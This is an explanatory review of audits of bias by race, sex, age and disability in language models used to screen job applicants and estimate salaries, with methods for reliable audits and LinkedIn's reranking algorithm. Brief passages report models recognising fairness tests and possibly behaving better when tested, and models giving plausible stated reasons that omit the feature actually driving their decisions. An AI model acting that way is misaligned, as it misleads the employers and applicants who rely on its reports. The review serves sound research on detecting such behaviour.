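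Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex in the résumés and interview transcripts, and asked eight models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 and most of the others rated women above men and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The gaps were moderate, and smaller in Mistral's models. A later version of the study tested eleven models. Its *Supplemental Material* reports gaps of a few percentage points in hiring rates, which were largest when only applicants with the top rating passed.

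| Audit | What GPT-3.5 gave | Women compared with men | Black applicants compared with White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | 1.92 points less often advanced | 2.12 points less often advanced |
| An and colleagues | A score out of 100 | 0.45 points higher | Women 0.16 higher, men 0.30 lower |
| Gaebler and colleagues | A rating out of 5 | Higher | Higher |
| Iso and colleagues | A rating out of 10 | No effect detected | Almost no effect detected |

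Iso and colleagues found almost no effect, and this result is the easiest to explain. For GPT-3.5, their only nonzero coefficient for race or gender is −0.0097, for Black names in one group of occupations. A rating out of 10 is coarse, so a slight preference will usually leave it unchanged. A yes-or-no answer is even coarser, but Gao's team had tens of thousands of pairs, so they could detect the few answers that changed.

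Iso and colleagues looked for effects in each occupation separately, with 800 ratings in each, or about 400 pairs of a man and a woman. If GPT-3.5 had treated 400 pairs as it treated the gender pairs in Gao's audit, it would have advanced only the man in about 15 pairs and only the woman in about 7. McNemar's statistic would be (8 − 1)² ÷ 22, or 2.2, which is too low to be statistically significant.

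The penalty in their regression also removes small effects. If *n* ratings are split equally between men and women, the penalty shrinks a raw gap of *b* points by 2λ/*n*, or to zero if *b* is smaller than that. With 800 ratings and a hypothetical λ of 8, it would remove any gap below 0.02 points. A coefficient of zero therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 ignored names, because the penalty may have removed a small effect.

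It is harder to explain why GPT-3.5 favoured men in one audit and women in two others. The teams did not all use the same version of the model, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of a single version. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

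The wording of the prompt also doesn't explain much within each study. An and colleagues got similar results when they added full job advertisements. Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, stopped asking for a written summary before the rating, and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority applicants each time.

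The difference may partly reflect which applicants were near the cut-off. In Gao's audit, GPT-3.5 rejected only 9% of applicants, so a name could change the outcome only for those near the bottom. The study by An and colleagues used an 80-point cut-off, which tests the effect of names nearer the top. A model that favoured strong Black applicants but disfavoured weak ones could produce opposite results at the two cut-offs. Nobody has tested this in GPT-3.5, but the evidence below on missing work experience suggests that newer models behave in a similar way.

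### Salary estimates

Models that favour women when choosing whom to advance may still estimate lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created versions of 2,484 anonymised résumés for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the jobs, education and skills in each résumé the same. Five models, including GPT-3.5, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

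Besides using different names, the researchers described men in words such as "decisive" and women in words such as "empathetic", because real applications and references often follow that pattern. They then crossed the two kinds of cue in 300 of the résumés, giving some women the typically male wording and some men the typically female wording. They used the other four models for this test because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

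With the wording held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the recruiter's estimate by $911 in Mistral, $1,171 in Llama and $1,208 in DeepSeek, but made no significant difference in GPT-4o-mini. For the senior HR expert, the effect was significant only in Llama. Typically male wording raised the estimate in every model and both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%. An audit that changes only the name on a résumé would miss the effect of wording, which may cost women as much as the name does.

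These results don't necessarily contradict the yes-or-no audit, in which DeepSeek advanced women more often than men. A model may give women lower salary estimates because women earn less in the labour market, not because it rates them as less suitable. But an employer who used the estimate to set an offer would carry the existing pay gap into the new job.

Differences by race varied between models. When the models acted as recruiters and considered the whole profile, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups of the same sex were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Keita and colleagues also tested whether models recognised each group. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of the profiles, but identified the White versions in only 8% of answers. Most of the other answers for White versions were that the group couldn't be determined.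 The study's comparisons with White applicants are therefore often comparisons with someone whose race the model did not identify.

### Black men and Black women

An average for all Black applicants can hide opposite effects on men and women. In the scores from An and colleagues, a White woman scored 0.223 points higher than a White man, and a Black man scored 0.303 points lower. If the effects of race and gender added up, a Black woman would score 0.080 points below a White man (0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080). She scored 0.379 points above him, and the 0.459-point difference between the expected and actual scores is the interaction between race and gender.

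The average gap between Black and White applicants in the same data is only 0.074 points, about a quarter of what Black men lost.

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-3.5. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, reports results from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below White men with identical qualifications. Gao and colleagues found that models of a similar age treated Black-named applicants as well as White-named ones or better, but they report only one racial gap per model, averaged over men and women. Both findings could be right if Black women's gains offset Black men's losses.

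A newer study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with 70,800 comparisons per model. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender and race, instead of suggesting them through a name, and whether the candidate reported a disability. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. The study did not find an interaction between race and gender, so the two advantages multiply, and a Black woman would be selected about 22% more often than a White man.

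The difference may arise because the models in this study are mostly newer, because of how the résumés conveyed race, or both. A model may associate a name such as Jamal with class or neighbourhood, while a form entry such as "Black or African American" may prompt it to apply what it learned about fairness. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same models on the same résumés with each kind of cue.

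### Age and disability

The clearest penalty in recent audits is for age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They generated the candidates from patterns in a database of nearly 100 million online career profiles, most from LinkedIn, then changed one candidate's name and graduation date. All ten post-trained models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Human employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues had an age gap of about 0.6 points, though forcing a choice between two people magnifies small preferences more than judging each person alone.

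Only the graduation date suggested age, so the older candidates had the same skills and career as the younger ones but had taken longer to build them. Some of the penalty may be for slow progress. This could also explain why GPT-4o mini scored older applicants higher in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, where the résumés gave older people more experience.

An age preference does more harm if many employers' models share it. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. This happened to 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Human employers differ more from one another, at least in how they treat Black applicants, so an applicant rejected by one company could do better at another.

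Results for disability vary more between models. Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models selected candidates who reported a disability 6% less often on average, though some models favoured them. In the studies of human employers they use for comparison, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. Wording may also matter. Wilson and Caliskan cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT ranked résumés highest in only 25% of cases when they mentioned disability through an award.

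Wang and colleagues also tested résumés that listed no work experience and therefore gave no evidence of skills. Post-trained models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than others for this. When a résumé did include evidence of skills, the models gave all three groups more credit for it than they gave other candidates. A model can therefore favour women on average and still disadvantage a woman looking for her first job.

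### Did post-training reverse the bias?

To explain the change since 2023, Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced its pretraining text's preference for White applicants. In their view, developers then used post-training to discourage discrimination, which pushed later models too far the other way, and the newest models are returning to neutrality as the methods improve.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also suggests post-training as a possible cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that all 22 gender biases it detected across six models and three tasks favoured women, and that every racial or ethnic bias favoured a minority group. Because models from several developers had the same tendency, a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely cause. But developers share much of their pretraining text and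 their post-training methods, so either could be responsible.

Comparisons within model families give limited support to the idea that newer models are more neutral. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-named applicants, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-named ones, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, the preference for women shrank from 5.80 to 0.41 points, while the preference for Black-named applicants grew slightly, from 0.35 to 0.70. The two Llama models differ nearly ninefold in size. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has one of the largest racial gaps, so a general return to neutrality is doubtful.

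New generations also differ in their pretraining data, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of post-training. Older models also weren't consistently biased towards White people and men. Iso and colleagues found racial effects in about 80% of occupations for the first Llama model, but in the same group of occupations its ratings favoured Hispanic names by 0.31 points and disfavoured Asian ones by 0.24. That model barely distinguished suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so the effects of names on its ratings may have been erratic too. Wang and Wu (2024) found in *JobFair* that seven of ten models were already biased against men in at least one industry.

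A better test compares a base model, which has only had pretraining, with its own post-trained version. Wang and colleagues did this with ten matched pairs. The percentages below follow from the changes they published:

| Candidates compared | Selection advantage in base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black with White | +1.9% | +10.0% |
| Disabled with non-disabled | −3.4% | −8.4% |

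Post-training made the gaps much larger but didn't reverse any of them. On average, the base models already slightly favored women and Black candidates. If pretraining text had given these models a strong preference for White men, it should have appeared in their decisions.

Post-training also made the models' choices depend far more on qualifications. Base models chose almost at random, and education, experience and skills barely affected their choices. After post-training, the weights on these qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, while the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large. A statistical model fitted to near-random choices gives every feature a small weight, because noise hides the features' effects. Much of the apparent growth in bias could therefore come from the models becoming able to do the task, which would reveal preferences they already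 had.

This explanation doesn't account for all of the growth, since the advantages for women and Black candidates increased somewhat more than the weight of any qualification. The disability penalty, however, grew less than the weights on qualifications, to about 2.5 times its size in the base models. Disabled candidates now lose more places because of it, although it is smaller relative to a year of education or experience than it was in the base models.

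Bone and colleagues also compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, but used names to signal race and gender. On average, post-training moved the models towards Black candidates by between one and two percentage points. Two models accounted for nearly all of this change. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 put Black candidates 7.1 points behind White ones, and its post-trained version put them 0.2 behind. IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points behind to 1.0 ahead. Both models ended up close to neutral, which fits the idea that post-training removes a pretrained preference for White applicants. The average shift towards women also depended heavily on one model, and fell to 0.5 points without it.

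The two studies' results may differ because they used different cues. Post-training data contain many explicit discussions of race and gender, so a model could learn to react strongly when a résumé states a candidate's race but only weakly when a name suggests it. The two teams also tested mostly different models. In a related test, Fuentes and Mueller compared how much expertise base and post-trained models attribute to users. Post-training generally raised the scores but largely preserved the order of demographic groups, which also suggests that post-training adjusts existing associations more than it replaces them.

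The evidence that post-training adds a new bias is strongest for age. In the study by Bone and colleagues, post-training reduced the rate at which models chose older candidates by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point penalty for older candidates. Greater attention to qualifications might explain some of this, if the models learned to notice that older candidates had achieved less in the time available. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, suggest that most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers can't simply skip this stage, because it also brought the greatest improvement in judging qualifications.

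Because Olmo's training data is public, Wang and colleagues could search it for a reason why disability fared worse than race and gender. They looked at 110,295 examples from the safety part of the post-training data. Gender came up in 5.8% of them, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. Examples that argued for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that models favour the groups whose equality is defended most often in their training data, but it is a correlation across three groups in one family of models. A developer could test the idea by post-training the same base model twice, with more examples about disability the second time, and repeating the audit.

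Quirks of individual names are less likely to explain the recent results. They could have affected Wilson and Caliskan's results, which came from few names and were sensitive to how common those names were. But Bone and colleagues used about 500 names for each combination of race and sex, and Wang and colleagues used none. Changes in pretraining data remain a serious alternative explanation for the reversal between 2023 models and later ones, because no comparison of base and post-trained versions includes GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

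## How to measure a hiring judgment reliably

Audits disagree partly because of flaws in their methods. The order in which a model reads two résumés can change its choice. A model may treat groups alike only because it can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones, and a test that finds no gap between groups may have been too small to detect one. Researchers have remedies for most of these flaws, and an employer can combine those remedies in its own audit.

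### Which candidate comes first

A model comparing two CVs may favour the one listed first. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 language models 700 job descriptions from 70 occupations. Each description came with two CVs from that occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado then presented every pair again with the names swapped, so each CV appeared under both names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. All 22 significantly favoured women, and 21 favoured the first-listed candidate.

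A small example shows how swapping separates the two effects. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of equally qualified women and men, once in each order. It chooses the woman 70 times when she comes first and 44 times when she comes second. Write *g* for the advantage of being a woman and *p* for the advantage of coming first, both in percentage points:

50 + *g* + *p* = 70

50 + *g* − *p* = 44

Adding the equations gives *g* = 7 and subtracting them gives *p* = 13, both close to the effects Rozado found. A researcher who always listed the woman first would report that the model chose women 70% of the time, while one who always listed her second would report that it favoured men.

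The labels in a prompt can also affect which candidate a model chooses. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Once men and women had each label equally often, the gender gap disappeared, which is good evidence that the names had caused the gap.

Later models can have the opposite position effect. All four models in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured the résumé that came second, and two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose the better résumé less than half the time when it came first. When the models had to pick one of four candidates, the best candidate was chosen most often when listed last. Because the direction varies, an auditor has to measure the effect in the model being audited and can't borrow a correction from another study.

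Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position from the estimated gap between groups, but it doesn't help an applicant whose résumé the model reads only once, in an unfavorable position. An employer that compares candidates in pairs can run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie.

### Whether the model may call a tie

The models in Rozado's study had to choose between candidates, and a forced choice magnifies small preferences. When the same models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference was not significant in any single model.

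Allowing ties creates a different problem, because a test in which every answer is a tie can't reveal a preference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four applications to rank and allowed ties. The models tied every set in which the applications were identical except for names that suggested different races. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were being careful about race.

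Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by disguising the comparison. They put four applications of different quality in each set and rotated the names, so that every racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models never ranked all four applications in a set as equal. In hiring, names had no detectable effect on the rankings, while being listed first raised an application by 0.11 of a rank. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, the position effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the data can't rule out that the two are equal.

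The disguise also made the test harder to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real hiring. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what it had been for. The models described 89% of the sets with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised sets.

The wording of that question also mattered. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models picked the fairness test for 70% of the disguised sets. They also picked it for 74% of comparable sets with no racial contrast, so most of this apparent recognition came from the list.

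Whether an audit should allow ties depends on how the employer uses the model. If recruiters ask for the best five of fifty applicants, the model has to break ties, so the audit should force it to. If they ask about one applicant at a time, a forced comparison exaggerates the effect of names on their decisions.

### Can the model recognise the better candidate?

A model that picked applicants at random would pass any test of equal treatment. Castleman and colleagues therefore built pairs of résumés for which the right answer is known. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, they generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, weaker versions that lacked one to three of them, and stronger versions that added one to three of the preferred qualifications.

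If one candidate has every qualification for the job that another has, and at least one more, a valid screener must choose the first. If both have the same relevant qualifications, it should decline to choose. To create equally qualified pairs, Castleman and colleagues reworded one résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race or sex.

The table shows results for six of the nine models. Where a cell has two figures, they are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

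| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 98%, 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74%, 82% | 96%, 99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 73%, 81% | 18% |

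The results for Llama 3.3 70B show why an audit needs both kinds of pair. The model almost always declined to choose between equal candidates, but it also declined in many pairs where one was plainly better, and these abstentions made up 94% of its errors. A model that never chose anyone would score 100% in the last column and zero in the others.

Unlike the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, several of these models often chose between equal candidates even though they could decline. The rewording may explain the difference, since a model can't respond to differences in wording when both texts are the same. The models sometimes justified a choice by citing an advantage that didn't exist, such as better formatting. When awards or memberships revealed race and sex, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of the relevant pairs and the other groups in an average of 24%.

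These scores probably overstate how well the models judge candidates. On real résumés posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of nine points. The rule that more listed qualifications make a better candidate is also a simplification. *Can AI Judge You?* used the same method to write 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked 15 specialists to check the intended order. Agreement averaged 81%. A model that scores 99% has therefore followed the rule almost perfectly, but a specialist might sometimes have chosen differently.

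The form of the answer affects how much of a model's judgment an audit can detect. For a backend software job, MiniMax-M3 scored the basic résumé 72 out of 100 on average. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When the model could answer only yes or no, it shortlisted every version. When asked to mark each qualification as present or absent, it correctly marked only 26% of the removed qualifications as absent, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

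### Competence or keywords

A model can also appear competent by matching words. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025, revised 2026) tested 13 model variants, drawn from the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025, on résumés from finance, human resources and bank fraud management. The models rated each résumé for the job it suited and for the other two. For the human resources job, the standard version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 points out of 100, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24, while Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89.

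Webster then wrote two résumés for a service worker applying to be a finance director. Neither contained relevant experience, but one was full of finance terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the plain résumé 15 points and the other 92. The slower model behind Mistral's Le Chat gave them 10 and 89.5. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores, and ChatGPT's response described the one full of finance terms as reading like satire.

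In Webster's bias test, Grok had looked like the fairest model. For two of the three jobs, its average scores were identical for every racial group and both sexes. Webster calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality", because a model that gives nearly everyone 92 points can hardly favour anyone. The test used only a handful of résumés and submitted each a few times to models that are now old, so it is poor evidence about today's chatbots. But an employer can repeat it in an afternoon, and a model that fails it shouldn't be used to screen applicants, even if it treats all groups equally.

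### Effects that averages hide

Names can change individual outcomes a good deal while group averages stay almost the same. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, presenting each career under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. Three sentences of each summary reported the applicant's experience, and a fourth assessed how well that experience suited the job. On average, the names barely affected how positive the summaries sounded. The largest difference was under 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

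The differences were in the small share of cases with unusually large changes. For one chief executive candidate, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and of "staff management" when it was a Black man's. The second phrase implies that the candidate has managed staff.

To see whether such wording matters, Nghiem and colleagues asked two models to score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The summaries almost never contained the applicant's name, so the name could affect scores based on them only through the wording. When GPT-4o-mini scored applicants from their résumés, the highest and lowest scores for the eight versions differed by at least two points in 5.4% of cases. This rose to 14.0% when it used only the assessing sentence. For Gemma, the figure rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. When the models used the whole summary, the figures were close to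 those for the résumés.

No group consistently gained or lost from the assessing sentences. An audit of group averages would have found a small racial bias in the résumé scores but no problem with the assessing sentences, even though they made individual scores less stable.

Much of this instability has little to do with race or sex. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the models twice under the same name to measure how much the text varied without a name change. Where changing the name produced an unusually large shift, a rerun under the same name did too in 72% to 88% of cases. Some combinations of résumé and job produce unstable results, and a new name is one of many things that can change them. Running a model twice is therefore an easy way to find most of the applicants whose results need a human check, without guessing anyone's race.

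### Merit compared with identity

Whether a gap is large depends partly on how strongly the model responds to real differences between candidates. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, developed measures for this in an audit of nine models that gave salary and pricing advice to Indian technology workers. They stated one fact about a person's identity in each prompt, such as caste, religion or home region. Advice isn't résumé screening, but the measures would work for any numerical judgment. They are based on the relative gap between two answers *a* and *b*:

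gap = |*a* − *b*| ÷ ((*a* + *b*)/2) × 100%

Merit sensitivity is the average gap between people with the same identity but different qualifications. Profile rank agreement measures whether the model ranks the same people in the same order whatever their identity. It is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

Suppose a model suggests these salaries, in any currency:

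| Candidate | Identity X | Identity Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 8 |
| Middling | 12 | 10 |
| Strong | 15 | 12 |

For identity X, the gaps between candidates are 18%, 22% and 40%, so merit sensitivity is about 27%. The gaps between the two identities are 22%, 18% and 22%, or about 21% on average, so identity matters nearly as much as qualifications. Rank agreement is still 1 because the candidates are in the same order in both columns. If the middling and strong candidates swapped salaries under identity Y, rank agreement would fall to 0.5, and identity would also affect which candidate the model ranks higher.

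In the real data, rank agreement was almost perfect for most models when they estimated starting salaries and raises, but much lower when they recommended counter-offers. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average.

Nair and colleagues also counted how often a gap exceeded 10%, which separates frequent small differences from rare large ones. On English prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger average gap than Gemini 3 Flash (14.3% against 8.3%), but fewer of its gaps exceeded 10% (19.3% against 25.2%), so Claude's advice changed materially less often but by more when it did.

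The relative gap ignores direction, so random variation between answers always increases it. Nair and colleagues therefore also used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the same identities come out ahead every time and close to 0 if the order keeps changing. DeepSeek V3.2 had an average gap of 32.7% but a *W* of only about 0.11, so much of its gap may be noise. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller gap, 12.0%, but the most consistent order, with a *W* of 0.27 in English. A consistent disadvantage is worse for the group concerned because its members can't expect a better result from another attempt.

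### Reasons that models leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a recruiter might read it to look for bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tests how much bias the recruiter would miss. It defines a bias as unverbalised if it meets two conditions. First, changing one feature of the input must shift the model's decisions significantly in one direction, by the same McNemar's test that Gao and colleagues used. Second, the reasoning must cite that feature as a justification in no more than 30% of the input pairs that get different decisions.

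A language model read a small sample of applications and proposed features that might matter, and another rewrote the applications with each feature added or removed. Because the researchers didn't choose the features themselves, this method can uncover preferences that nobody thought to look for. Running many tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of features tested.

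In hiring, the unstated effects were about three to five percentage points, and most concerned race or sex. One model, QwQ-32B, also advanced applicants who spoke Spanish four percentage points more often, usually without giving Spanish as a reason. The other six models gave it as a reason too often for it to count as unstated. Spanish may well be useful in some of these jobs, so an unstated preference isn't necessarily unfair.

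A model can give plausible reasons for either decision. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same loan application twice, with only one sentence about the applicant's religion changed. It rejected one version on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

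The exact count of unstated biases is uncertain. A language model judged whether the reasoning cited a feature, a limit other than 30% could give a different count, and about a third of the effects found across hiring, loans and university admissions have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Whatever the exact count, a model's stated reasons can reveal a bad rule or a factual mistake, such as a licence the model overlooked, but if they never mention race, that is not evidence that race had no effect.

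Examining a model's internal activity can reveal what its written reasons omit. When Fuentes and Mueller pushed a small model's activations towards the pattern for expertise, it recommended more applicants. Employers who rent a commercial model can't run this kind of experiment because they don't have access to the model's internals. The experiment also shows only that an internal pattern can change decisions, not that real applicants' names activate it. An auditor still has to change applicants' names to find out whether names affect the model's decisions.

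### When finding nothing is informative

A test that finds no bias is informative only if it would have detected any that existed. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that audits rarely check this. Its own audit of three models included a positive control, which compared candidates of different quality because that difference ought to affect the models' judgments. It also tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and mentioning cultural fit. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout, which is more convincing than a null result from one prompt.

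A positive control of this kind shows that a model can respond to large differences, but not that the audit could detect a small gap between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this more directly by adding artificial gaps to some of their ranking data. They estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

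Vohra and Ravikiran needed a sensitive test because the effect they were looking for was small. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions for one group. Their first hiring test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.25 positions, so finding no gap did not rule out an effect as small as the earlier one. After adding 12,000 more ranked applications, they could rule out a gap between Black and White applicants larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, their tests remained too weak to rule out a penalty of the size found in the aid study.

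Researchers also need to check for false positives. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, a scheduling error gave Black-named applicants weaker applications, which made one version seem to lower those applicants' ratings by 0.32 points out of 5. On shared applications, the new wording had an effect of 0.01 points. *Minimal But Conditional* describes a similar case, in which most of an apparent preference for experienced candidates came from how the researchers had built the résumés.

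### A worked audit

Suppose an employer has a language model read each application and answer yes or no to a phone interview. It wants to know whether the model advances White-named and Black-named applicants at rates at least two percentage points apart, which is about the gap among large US employers. It could proceed as follows:

1. Use the same model version, prompt and answer format as the recruiters. Show the model one résumé per fresh session, so that order can't matter and it never sees the two copies together.
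2. Before collecting data, write down the main comparison, the two-point threshold and any other tests.
3. Take 2,200 job postings and one résumé for each, including weak, borderline and strong applicants. Make one copy with a Black-sounding name and one with a White-sounding name, drawn from a long list. In separate sessions, ask the model what each name suggests, as Webster did, to confirm that it picks up the cue.
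4. Remove a required qualification from a few hundred of the résumés and check that the model advances them less often.
5. Run a few hundred unchanged résumés twice under the same name, to learn how often the answer changes by itself.
6. Collect the answers and count the split pairs, in which only one of the two copies advanced.
7. In a spare copy of the data, choose 44 pairs at random in which both applicants advanced, and change the Black-named applicant's answer to no. The analysis should then show a gap two points higher, since 44 is 2% of 2,200.

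The number of pairs follows from how often the answers split. Score a pair as 1 if only the White-named applicant advances, −1 if only the Black-named one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, δ. If a share *d* of the pairs split, the standard error of the gap over *n* pairs is

SE = √((*d* − δ²)/*n*)

A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 standard errors, the multiple behind Vohra and Ravikiran's detection limits too. Solving for *n* gives

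*n* = 2.8² × (*d* − δ²)/δ²

If 10% of pairs split, the employer needs 7.84 × 0.0996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,950 pairs, to detect a two-point gap. If 20% split, it needs 3,900. In Gao and colleagues' audit, about 6% of pairs split for GPT-3.5-turbo and 7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and at those rates the employer would need roughly 1,150 to 1,450 pairs. A small pilot will show which split rate to expect. If each résumé instead went out under only one name and half of all applicants advanced, the employer would need 9,800 résumés per group.

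Ruling out a two-point gap takes slightly more data than detecting one. The employer can rule it out if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 points. If the true gap is zero and 10% of pairs split, about 2,150 pairs give an 80% chance of getting such an interval, so the plan uses 2,200.

With 2,200 pairs and 220 splits, the audit could end in three ways:

| Only the White-named applicant advanced | Only the Black-named applicant advanced | Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
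|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 88 | 2.0 points | 0.9 to 3.1 | The model favours White-named applicants |
| 114 | 106 | 0.4 points | −0.7 to 1.5 | A two-point gap is ruled out |
| 122 | 98 | 1.1 points | 0.0 to 2.2 | Undecided, so more pairs are needed |

A smaller audit would usually be inconclusive. With 400 pairs, if the two profiles received different decisions in 10% of pairs, a true two-percentage-point gap would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time.

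Rerunning the same résumés shows only how much the model's judgments of those applicants vary, so the employer still needs new ones. Pairs that share a job posting also add less information than pairs that each have their own, since the model is likely to treat them alike. If each posting were used for four pairs whose results had a correlation of 0.1, the employer would need 1.3 times as many pairs, or about 2,900.

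The employer should also report the gap separately for men and women, because a penalty for Black men can cancel out an advantage for Black women. It needs a separate set of 2,200 pairs to measure each gap. To detect a two-point difference between the two gaps, the employer would need about 3,900 pairs of men and the same number of pairs of women.

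## Adjusting the ranked list: LinkedIn's method and an outside test of it

A platform that finds too few women near the top of its search results can reorder the list without changing the model. LinkedIn began doing this for recruiters' searches in 2018 and published the algorithm and its own test results. Outside researchers examined the search results in 2025 and found that women were still scarce in the top positions.

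### A minimum at every place

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn adjusts the ranked list in LinkedIn Recruiter, its tool for finding candidates. A search retrieves the members who meet the recruiter's criteria, and models trained on past behaviour score them. An algorithm then reorders the list so that the gender mix near the top matches the mix among all the members retrieved.

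The match can't be exact, because 40% of four places is 1.6 people. Write *p* for a group's share of the pool and *k* for the number of places counted from the top. The rule is

⌊*pk*⌋ ≤ the group's members in the first *k* places ≤ ⌈*pk*⌉

where the brackets mean rounding down on the left and up on the right. If women are 40% of the pool, the first four places should include one or two of them.

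LinkedIn chose an algorithm called DetGreedy, short for "deterministic greedy", which fills the list from the top:

1. Calculate each group's minimum and maximum for the list up to the next place.
2. If any group would fall below its minimum, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are short.
3. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.
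4. Update the counts and move to the next place.

Suppose women make up 40% of a pool. The best men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, and the best women score 0.85 and 0.80.

| Place | Women allowed so far | Men allowed so far | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Man, 0.95 | Higher score |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Man, 0.93 | Higher score |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Woman, 0.85 | Women are below their minimum |
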